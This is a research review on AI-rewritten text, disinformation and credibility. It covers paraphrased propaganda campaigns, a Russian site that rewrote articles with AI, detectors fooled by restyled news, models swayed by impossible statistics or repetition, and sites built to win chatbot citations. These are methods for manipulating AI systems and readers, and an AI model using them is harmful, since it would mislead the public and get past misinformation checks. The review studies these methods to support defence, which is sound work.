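The LinkedIn posts were not selected for being false, and people writing under their own names for colleagues and employers probably make few crude mistakes. The result therefore applies more to tidy professional writing than to anonymous health advice.

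Readers can find a text more credible even after it has lost much of its evidence. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had copies of Gemini 3 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, one copy to the next. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. The researchers tracked 26 details, such as names, percentages and hedges, in one of the texts, an invented news story about library renovations. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted better than quotations, survey figures and hedges.

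The versions in this experiment came from the same text but differed in content as well as style, so the results can't show how much of the extra credibility came from style. A reader might prefer the shorter version because it no longer mentioned the councillor who expected the renovations to go over budget.

### Paraphrases that hide repetition

Readers who see many accounts publish exactly the same words may suspect a coordinated campaign, and paraphrasing hides that pattern. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such paraphrasing with messages from two American disinformation campaigns. One claimed that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen, and the other that an elite group was using the COVID-19 pandemic to gain money and power.

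The researchers divided 1,200 Americans into three groups. One group saw feeds in which seven of the ten posts were identical copies of a campaign message, another saw AI paraphrases instead of the copies, and a control group saw other posts. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, which made roughly the same claims but used a 44% more varied vocabulary.

The paraphrases also kept an informal style, because the researchers had asked for one. One original falsely called a vaccine more dangerous than the virus and warned of "thrombosis" and "embolism". Its paraphrases replaced these terms with "blood clots" but still used exclamation marks. The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing visible repetition more than that of removing a crude style.

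The table shows the differences between groups, with p-values in brackets. Participants rated belief on a six-point scale.

| Outcome | Paraphrases vs control | Copies vs control | Paraphrases vs copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus on the broad claim | +1.73 (0.022) | +1.20 (0.112) | +0.53 (0.487) |
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.13 (0.091) | +0.01 (0.939) | +0.11 (0.095) |
| Belief in the broad claim | +0.02 (0.770) | +0.08 (0.237) | −0.08 (0.227) |
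| Belief in a related claim | +0.05 (0.460) | +0.13 (0.051) | −0.06 (0.375) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.06 (0.341) | −0.19 (<0.001) | +0.08 (0.075) |

The paraphrases reliably increased the impression that other people agreed with the false claim, and the copies did not. But the difference between the two groups was small and could easily be due to chance, so the results don't establish that paraphrasing a message creates more apparent agreement than copying it.

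Neither copies nor paraphrases reliably increased belief across all participants. Copies made people less willing to share a post, perhaps because the repetition was obvious or boring, while paraphrases had no reliable effect on sharing. The difference between copies and paraphrases was again not statistically significant.

Among Republicans, the paraphrases did raise belief in the exact claim, by 0.30 points more than among Democrats (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence because the p-value is close to the significance threshold, the analysis was unplanned, and Dash and colleagues looked for effects of both party and prior familiarity on every outcome. Republicans in the control group already believed the claims more, averaging 3.93 compared with 2.01 for Democrats. Repetition may work better on people who find a claim plausible, but the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

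Paraphrasing also did not hide the posts' purpose. When asked how far the posts were meant to persuade them, people rated the copies 5.14 and the paraphrases 5.20 on a six-point scale. Some people noticed the copying and, when asked to recall the messages, wrote only that somebody had copied and pasted them.

The researchers think the experiment may underestimate the danger, because a real campaign can reach people for weeks rather than in one short session. But seven similar messages among ten posts is an unusually high proportion, and a feed with fewer might have less effect.

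### A propaganda site that switched to AI

A real disinformation campaign became much more productive when it started using AI, but its articles did not become more persuasive. DC Weekly, a website belonging to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Its operators used to copy articles almost word for word from sites such as RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. On 20 September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

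Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November that year. After the switch, it published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as during its busier period before AI. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Other changes inside the operation may also have contributed to the increase.

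A survey of 880 Americans used ten randomly selected articles about the war in Ukraine from each of two periods, before and after the website switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly but not reliably more persuasive. Ratings of the website's credibility differed between the two periods by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51).

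The two sets of articles shared a website, a layout and a broad topic, but they came from different sources and made different claims. The copied articles came from established outlets, so they probably had few spelling mistakes or other crude features to remove. The rewriting also added a slant. Model notes accidentally left in some articles show that the operators wanted a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO. The steady results could mean that rewriting had no effect, or that its advantages and disadvantages cancelled out.

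Even if each article persuades the same share of its readers as before, a campaign that uses AI to publish 2.4 times as many articles could mislead more people. This depends on whether the extra articles find extra readers, which Wack and colleagues did not measure.

### Disinformation written by AI and by people

Older experiments show that AI can write persuasive propaganda, but not that its style makes it persuasive. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested new articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same six topics as covert propaganda from Russia or Iran. In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim without reading the article, 47.4% agreed after reading the original propaganda, and 43.5% agreed after reading an AI article.

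Two of the 18 AI articles didn't make the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6% and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer reliable, so some of the apparent difference in persuasiveness came from a difference in content. The originals contained typing and grammatical errors, yet they nearly doubled agreement.

Later comparisons conflict. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, summarised in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 697 people recognised 92% of false tweets by humans as false, and 89% of those by GPT-3. But Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, found that people rated AI-generated fake news about COVID-19 as 19.67% less accurate than the human-written kind. These researchers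 suggest that people may judge tweets differently from news. Differences between the claims could also explain the conflict, because an absurd claim is hard to believe even when it is well written.

In a more recent study, readers found disinformation written by AI more credible than disinformation written by people, but the report lacks the details needed to assess this result. In *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Jære reports that the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad and other researchers asked Americans to rate disinformation without telling them whether a person or AI had written it. The participants also found the AI texts more informative, and more of them wanted to continue reading the AI texts. To Alvestad's surprise, the AI texts did not score highly for emotional appeal.

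That pattern fits the success of Chen and Shu's calm, informative rewrites. But Jære does not say how many people took part, how large the differences were, or whether the AI and human texts made the same claims. The researchers do not appear to have published a paper on the test.

In an earlier conference paper (Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, 2025, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*), members of the same team studied only the texts and left readers' reactions to future research. They instructed five models to write more persuasive versions of 19 human-written propaganda articles. On average, all five used more persuasive techniques than the originals, especially emotionally loaded language. If the readers in the later test saw texts of this kind, the instruction to be more persuasive could explain the higher ratings, and AI rewriting without it might have no such effect.

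The largest comparison also included true news. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. They started with true and false items about the war in Ukraine and had GPT-4o expand each headline into a short item with an artificial picture. Each participant rated eight items on a four-point scale from "not real at all" to "completely real", and never saw both versions of the same story. The table shows the average ratings and the resulting discernment.

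| Countries | Version | True news | False news | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | Human | 2.54 | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | AI | 2.63 | 2.13 | 0.50 |
| Other | Human | 2.57 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Other | AI | 2.64 | 2.19 | 0.45 |

People believed the AI versions of false stories slightly more, by 0.05 points. They also believed the AI versions of true stories more, by 0.07 to 0.09 points, so they did not get worse at telling true stories from false ones.

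The two versions told the same underlying story, but the experiment did not hold length or picture constant, and either could have affected the ratings. Local experts also translated every item from English for readers in the other countries. Competent translators would have removed most of the differences in spelling and fluency between the two versions, so those readers would have had little of the original style to judge.

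### An experiment that would isolate style

To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need to test true and false claims, each in its original form and in a rewrite, with the source shown or hidden, for eight conditions in all. They would also need to test plain paraphrases and calm rewrites separately, because Chen and Shu's results for the two differed so much.

The originals should be real posts and articles, sampled without regard to how they are written. If researchers deliberately paired false claims with crude writing and true claims with careful writing, removing the style would inevitably make it harder for readers to tell true from false. The sample should include forum posts, because professional news contains too few spelling mistakes and words in all capitals to test their effect.

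Before readers see the texts, independent judges should check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original, with the same certainty and attribution. Both versions should also have the same layout and roughly the same length. Readers of both versions should then rate the same wording of the claim, because weaker claims are easier to accept. For example, researchers might ask readers of either version of the beetroot post how likely it is that beetroot can replace blood pressure tablets.

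With the source hidden, the main result would be:

loss of discernment = (T₁ − F₁) − (T₂ − F₂)

T and F are average belief in true and false claims, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark the original and rewritten versions. If rewriting lowered belief in true claims from 60 to 58 out of 100 and raised belief in false claims from 36 to 44, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 14, a loss of 10 points. Researchers could repeat the calculation with the source shown to test whether knowing the source makes up for the missing style cues.

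The number of participants needed depends on the question. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, each person rates two different claims in each of the eight conditions, and the ratings are independent. The experiment would then need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss averaged over the two source conditions. It would need about 1,130 people for the same chance of detecting a five-point difference between the loss with the source hidden and the loss with it shown. It would also need many different claims, because a result from a dozen stories may not apply to others, even with thousands of readers.

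## Do automated checkers depend on the same cues?

Software also judges text that AI has rewritten. Misinformation detectors can depend so heavily on style that they do worse than guessing on restyled news. AI assistants, which often have to choose between conflicting web pages before they answer a question, respond to a different mix of cues that varies greatly from one model to another.

### How a detector can learn style instead of truth

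A detector is usually a classifier trained on articles that people have labelled true or false. Training adjusts the program to match the labels more closely, using any feature that helps. Suppose that 90% of the false stories in a training set are sensational and 90% of the true ones are sober. A program that calls every sensational story false and every sober one true will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about the facts, which researchers call shortcut learning. On a collection with the opposite pattern, the same program will be right 10% of the time.

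In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite stories from 16 datasets so that a feature such as tone or word choice appeared in false stories during training and in true ones during testing. Five trained detectors averaged 77–80% accuracy on the original stories but only 6–23% after this reversal. Detectors trained on stories with altered sentiment also became better at classifying sentiment in unrelated texts, a task they hadn't been trained on.

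This is a worst case, because the researchers built the misleading pattern into the training data. When they used style differences already in the 16 datasets, one detector's accuracy fell on eight, rose on three and stayed the same on five.

Two general-purpose models, prompted but not trained to judge the stories, lost at most about six points. The paper attributes this to a deeper grasp of meaning, but the models had never trained on the misleading pairs, so they had no chance to learn this shortcut. They were also right only 54% and 59% of the time to begin with.

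Rewriting can also help a detector. The accuracy of one detector misled by tone rose from 9% to 59% when the researchers paraphrased the stories before both training and testing, because the paraphrases removed much of that cue.

### Restyled news

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 fake-news detectors on articles that a language model had rewritten, giving true stories a tabloid style and false ones the style of mainstream news. Every detector did worse on all three datasets. The largest drop in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 38.3 points, from 71.0 to 32.6. The abstract reports this as a drop of up to 38%, but the detector lost more than half its score.

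That detector was Llama 2, another general-purpose model working from a prompt. The ten detectors trained for the task lost between 2.6 and 31.8 points. They lost the least on a collection of celebrity news, at most 5.9 points, perhaps because true and false gossip already sound alike.

Plain paraphrasing harms detection less. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three models paraphrase true and false items about COVID-19, then tested 17 detectors on them. All 17 did best on the human originals, but none lost more than seven points of F1. BERT, a widely used language model, scored 93.0 on the originals and between 87.7 and 92.2 on the paraphrases. On a second dataset, of politicians' statements with six possible truth ratings, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. The detectors did little better than guessing even on the original statements, so their scores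 could not fall much.

Das and Dodge suspect that changes of sentiment caused some of the errors. In one example, a negative-sounding false item became mildly positive when paraphrased, and BERT no longer classified it as false. About 7% of one model's paraphrases shifted noticeably in sentiment, though many of these still scored high on similarity of meaning. That could account for a small drop in accuracy, but Das and Dodge examined only a few errors closely.

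The pattern resembles Chen and Shu's results for human readers, who did much worse on calm, serious rewrites than on plain paraphrases.

### Confident mistakes

A detector can pass difficult articles to a person if it reports low confidence on them. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested whether three small open models would report low confidence on restyled news. Llama 3 8B correctly judged 87% of the original articles in one dataset but only 37% in the hardest restyled version, while its confidence stayed near 95%.

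Half the articles in this dataset were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. As in Wu's experiment, the researchers restyled both true and false stories. They did not report errors separately for true and false stories, but a score of 37% means the model must have judged some false stories true and some true ones false. Even if it had misjudged every true story, it would also need to have misjudged 26% of the false ones to score that low, and the same holds the other way round.

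Singh and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sorted the model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If a model were 95% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its calibration error would be 0.35. Llama's calibration error on the original articles in that dataset was 0.016.

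In a separate comparison, adding an alarming tone harmed these models' performance much more than removing one. Each article had two sober rewrites and two sensational or emotional ones. The sober versions changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, depending on the model and dataset. The sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, and accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original level.

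GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote all the rewrites, and its emotional versions may be unusually similar to one another. Singh and colleagues also note that unfamiliar text might harm a model's performance on any task. Researchers could check this by asking the models to identify the topics of the same rewrites.

### True stories flagged as false

Restyling can also make detectors reject true stories. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that detectors tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. A detector may therefore reject an accurate but emotional account of a disaster. The researchers reduced the problem by training a detector on neutral versions of articles and neutralising each new article before the detector judged it.

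AI wording can cause false alarms too. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), one detector accepted 81% of true celebrity stories written by people, but only 24% of true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The cause was probably that every AI-written story in the training data was false, so the detector could do well by treating AI wording as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers added true paraphrased stories to the training data, the detector accepted 91% of such stories and caught more of the false stories written by people.

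Das and Dodge paraphrased both true and false items, so AI wording in their test did not indicate which items were true. A detector trained like Su's would perform poorly on articles from honest outlets that use AI for editing.

False alarms that vary by genre are harder to fix. Lai found two models that wrongly flagged true celebrity stories more often than true hard news. GPT-5.2 flagged 20.9% of the celebrity stories, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 17.5%. When 50 of these stories were rewritten as hard news, GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 22% to 32%.

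The models' explanations suggest why. In about a third of the 85 false alarms Lai examined, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and in a quarter they dismissed entertainment journalism as a genre. Asking DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 false alarms without measurably reducing its ability to catch false stories. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

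### What persuades a model that weighs sources

Unlike a detector, an AI assistant must choose which of several conflicting sources to follow. Early evidence suggested that style had little effect on this choice. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage.

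The models tended to favor passages closely related to the question, and making a passage more obviously relevant increased that preference. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or a slightly negative one, although people value both. But the models were given only short extracts without the page's address or design, so they had few signs of who had published the text. The models also dated from 2023 and included Llama 2 and GPT-4.

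Newer models differ widely in how much they care about a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes in which one source supported answer A and another supported B. They then swapped the two sources' records of past accuracy and measured the change:

effect of track record = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source does

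The table gives this effect for seven of the models, in percentage points, along with the effects of having independent evidence and of the order in which the text presented events. A large order effect, positive or negative, means that the model's choice depended on the order.

| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Effect of track record | Effect of independence | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
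| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |

All seven models could identify which source had the better record, but two almost never used this in their answers. The disputes had no single correct answer, so the table doesn't rank the models by accuracy. Still, a model whose answer changes with the order of the text but not with the reliability of the source is using the less informative cue. This behavior can change. In two Qwen models, an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of track record by 39 and 47 points compared with a structured list of the same evidence.

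Repetition can also influence models. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which repeating claims reversed 13 open models' preference for more credible sources. It also cites work in which several paraphrases of one argument outweighed distinct evidence.

### Text that sounds rigorous

Some recent models do respond strongly to one kind of style. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In some versions, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers measured how far the models followed it:

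reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

If the dissenter says that 49% of customers stayed, the others average 82% and the model answers 60%, its reliance is 0.67.

A dissenter who made a bare claim had little influence, but one who also gave a plausible description of the method had much more. Statistics increased that influence further, even when they were impossible. For example, one source claimed a margin only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, where about four points would be normal. Across the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet every model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed the claim alone, although other flaws were harder to spot.

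Jargon from the wrong field usually helped a source little more than a bare claim did. The models seem to have responded to text that resembled a real analysis, without checking whether its numbers made sense.

Although Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the statistics produces blanket scepticism rather than discernment, their figures show that it made some models, but not all, better at separating good evidence from bad. With an instruction to check the numbers, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. A detailed checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones.

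### Scientists and spiritual leaders

Models and people can also disagree about who is credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used obscure New-Age statements that an earlier study had attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point scale, 301 people from that study rated the statements 4.34 on average when they were attributed to the physicist and 3.69 when they were attributed to the spiritual leader.

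Six models rated the same statements, once in the role of each participant and once as themselves. In ten of the twelve tests, they rated the spiritual leader as more credible, and in the other two they rated the speakers about equally. When Guan replaced the New-Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy", the models rated the scientist as more credible in ten of the twelve. Both sets of statements were meaningless, so the models were responding to how well the wording suited the speaker.

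Each set contained only two statements. No people rated the physics versions, so they might react to the change of vocabulary too. In a second experiment, people's confidence in a religious belief fell by 0.61 points when an expert called the mechanism behind it "a mystery". When models played the same people, their confidence changed by between −0.25 and +0.09.

### When the model and the reader use different cues

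A reader of an AI answer depends on the model's choice of sources as well as its wording. Someone who saw the beetroot post might dismiss it because of the capitals. But a model that gives most weight to relevance might use the post because it directly answers a question about stopping blood pressure tablets, then restate it in clean prose, so the reader would never see the features that would have put them off.

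If a model and a reader rely on different cues, together they could catch more unreliable posts than the model alone, provided the reader also sees the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model accepts 20% of unreliable posts, the reader accepts 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would accept only 6% of unreliable posts. If the rewrite removes everything the reader would have used to object, the reader will accept all of the 20% that the model accepts.

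A model may still rely on better cues than a reader does. A model that relies on sources' track records, as GPT-6 Sol did, could reject the official-looking website that misled most of Wineburg and McGrew's students. But a reader can't tell from a fluent answer whether the model chose its sources for their track record, for their relevance or because they looked like careful analysis.

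## What do readers lose when an AI answer merges its sources?

When an AI answer merges several sources, readers lose nearly every cue to what each source looked like and where it appeared. Citations restore only some of these cues, and people rarely check them. Readers aren't always worse informed, because a model may choose better sources than they would have, or correct a falsehood they would have believed.

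### The steps of an AI answer

Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether beetroot can replace blood pressure tablets, and the model finds the forum post among other pages. The model first turns the question into searches. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that language models can split one question into several searches and often get their ranked results from an ordinary search engine. The reader doesn't see the searches or the results, so they can't tell whether hospitals or supplement shops dominated the list.

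The model then selects a few pages to use, and the reader doesn't see the ones it rejected. These choices vary widely. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when given the same question on the same day.

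The model works mainly with the text of the pages it merges. The beetroot post therefore loses the forum's design, the username, the date and the neighbouring threads, which might all be about miracle cures. It may also lose its replies, where someone might have described ending up in hospital after doing the same thing.

Disagreement between sources can disappear at this step too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines the summaries that Google places above its search results. One Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, although it cited one page that gave 2023 and another that gave 2024. Someone who read both pages would have noticed the conflict.

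When an AI model merges sources into one answer, it may drop their hedges, and readers can no longer recognise each source's genre. A joke, an advertisement, a patient's story and a clinical guideline can all become the same kind of paragraph.

Citations restore some provenance, since a link with a site's name tells readers where to look, though not what they would find there. But when Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*, they found that 21% of the statements in its Overviews were factual claims without a citation. About 9% of the Overviews cited nothing, rising to 18% for the questions the researchers considered riskiest.

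### The case for a list of results

The best-known argument for keeping the list of search results came before AI answers were common. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) responded to proposals, mainly from Google, for search systems that would answer questions as an expert would. They argued that finding relevant information quickly is only one purpose of search, and that removing steps to make search faster can also remove much of what people gain from it.

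Shah and Bender distinguish looking something up from learning about or investigating it. "How tall is Mount Fuji?" has a short answer, and readers lose little if a machine supplies it. Someone who asks how to prepare for climbing Mount Fuji may not yet know which questions matter, and can find out by comparing pages. Almost anyone can publish online, so people also need to know who produced a claim and with what agenda. Shah and Bender concluded that people who interact less with sources could find it harder to verify information, learn how to judge it and come across useful things by chance.

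Bender told the University of Washington (2022) about a friend who called a medical advice line suggested by a single answer. After a long time on hold, the friend reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender thought that a page of links would have made the different plans easy to spot, and that a person might have asked which plan the friend had before answering.

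Shah and Bender also argued that language models do no reasoning, even when they get a sum right. That claim has held up poorly, but their case for context doesn't depend on it, because a model that reasons perfectly could still give an answer that hides who said what.

### How people used lists

People often ignored the context that a list of search results gave them. Agnoli and colleagues cite studies estimating that users evaluate as few as the first three to five results. In Wineburg and McGrew's experiment, the students who preferred the breakaway paediatricians' site could see its whole design and were misled by it.

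Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, watched students use Google for more than a decade and describes searching as mentally taxing in the essay *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*. Pages that addressed a question directly were usually the worst or were selling something, while the better pages were slightly off the subject. Many people didn't know how to search within a page, so they skimmed it or started reading from the top. Skilled searchers first scanned the whole page of results to see what kinds of sources it contained and what they broadly agreed on. Caulfield found that people of all ages could learn to do this quickly, but few had been taught.

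*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) also notes that a written answer may spare people the effort of piecing one together from separate results.

Caulfield's own test supports both sides. Asked whether better shoes help with plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition, Google's AI gave some useful terms, such as "heel cups". But Caulfield couldn't tell whether the advice came from the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, or New Balance, a shoe company. Reading the results directly, Caulfield kept seeing advice to wear shoes indoors as well, which the question hadn't asked about. Shah and Bender wanted to protect this kind of chance discovery.

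Their argument therefore describes a real loss, but mostly for people who read the list with some care. Someone who would have opened the first link and believed it loses less context, and may do better with an answer based on several pages.

### Bad sources chosen

A wrong or misleading answer can have at least three causes. The model may choose a bad source, misreport a good one, or make a bad one sound reliable. Only the last directly involves style, but audits often count all three together.

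Google's Overviews generally cite respectable sources, but whether those sources are better than the ordinary search results depends on how far down the page a reader would have gone. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They rated the cited websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41.

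| Search results compared | Overview's sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overviews' average changes slightly from row to row because each comparison includes different searches. A reader who stops after three results would see slightly more credible sites than the Overview cites. The sites would be much less credible for a reader who might click anywhere on the page. The scale covered only 60% of the Overviews' links and 49% of the search results, so the comparison leaves out many sites.

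For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the Overviews had a small disadvantage. The Overviews cited only 44% of the pages in the top five results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more, and academic and government sites less. Their sources scored lower on four of six standard criteria, such as whether a qualified author or reviewer was identifiable, but each by less than 0.2 standard deviations. This roughly matches the table, since the study compared the Overviews only with the top five results.

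Chatbots did worse in a test by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It reported in May 2026 that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or sourcing. On foreign policy, 35% of answers cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

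Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the company's experts, calls the responses "expert-judged", but according to The Star, the experts' role was to help build the grading model. Counting citations also can't show whether an answer relies on RT or cites RT to correct it.

Some publishers now build websites that seem designed to attract chatbots. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR into ten such sites, each promoting one candidate for the US House of Representatives. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon called itself a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

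Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited this network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so AI answers can avoid relying on them. The problem isn't confined to one party. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man, in 22% of its answers about the election. Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

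The Beacon's stories may each have been accurate and looked like ordinary local reporting. The warning sign was the neighbouring articles, which a reader would see on the home page but not in ChatGPT's answer.

### Good sources misreported

About one claim in nine in Google's Overviews lacks proper support in the pages they cite. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check them against the cited pages. Of these claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages conflicted. In one Overview, for example, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

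The true rate may be lower, because the researchers didn't read the posts and videos that some Overviews cited. Even if those posts and videos had supported every disputed claim in the Overviews that cited them, about 5% of all claims would still lack support. Overviews with better sources weren't noticeably more faithful to them, so choosing good sources doesn't prevent unsupported claims.

The problem looks much larger in the health study, where Agnoli and colleagues estimate that a cited page supported only 57% of the statements that had citations (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%). For instance, one Overview told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but that advice wasn't on any of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 95% of claims about health.

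Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Agnoli's questions came from a set of realistic medical conversations and were much longer than a typical search. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, which is an easier test than requiring support from the pages cited for that statement. Their sample included only 74 health Overviews.

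A claim without support isn't necessarily false. When Agnoli and colleagues scored the Overviews against criteria written by doctors, those with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those with no citations did about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes partly from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that seem to match. If so, the citations may not show where the answer came from.

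The Overviews also left out much of what the doctors were looking for, earning only 22% of the available points for completeness, compared with 54% for accuracy. Where the doctors had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, 22% of the Overviews made at least one. The completeness score is low partly because the criteria were written for slightly longer answers. Even so, a reader may miss an important warning without knowing that the source contained it.

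Models can also name the wrong source. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism describe testing eight AI search tools in early 2025. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Some made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

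The researchers had chosen excerpts whose originals appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The task was therefore possible, but the test can't show how often search engines do better on other tasks. People also rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the tools have changed a lot since then. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* nevertheless treats the preference for copies as a continuing problem, because it breaks the link between a claim and the journalist who reported it.

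### Bad sources made to sound good

The standard example of lost register is from May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an old Reddit joke. Few people would have taken it seriously in a thread full of other jokes, but the Overview presented it in the style of a cooking tip.

The model chose a bad source, but the rewriting made the error worse. If the model had quoted the comment and labeled it "a joke on Reddit", the answer would have been useless but harmless. Most readers could still reject the advice because they knew not to eat glue. The beetroot claim is more dangerous because fewer people know enough to reject it.

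Google's Overviews now rarely cite Reddit, which accounted for 0.87% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected. Eleven platforms that host users' posts, including Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, made up 14% of citations but 50% of the links on the first pages of results. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite, with Overviews relying on such content more than ordinary results did. These findings show where the material comes from, but not whether a current model would recognise a joke.

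In a more recent case, from October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A viewer might have noticed an unnatural voice or an unfamiliar account, but a written summary contains neither.

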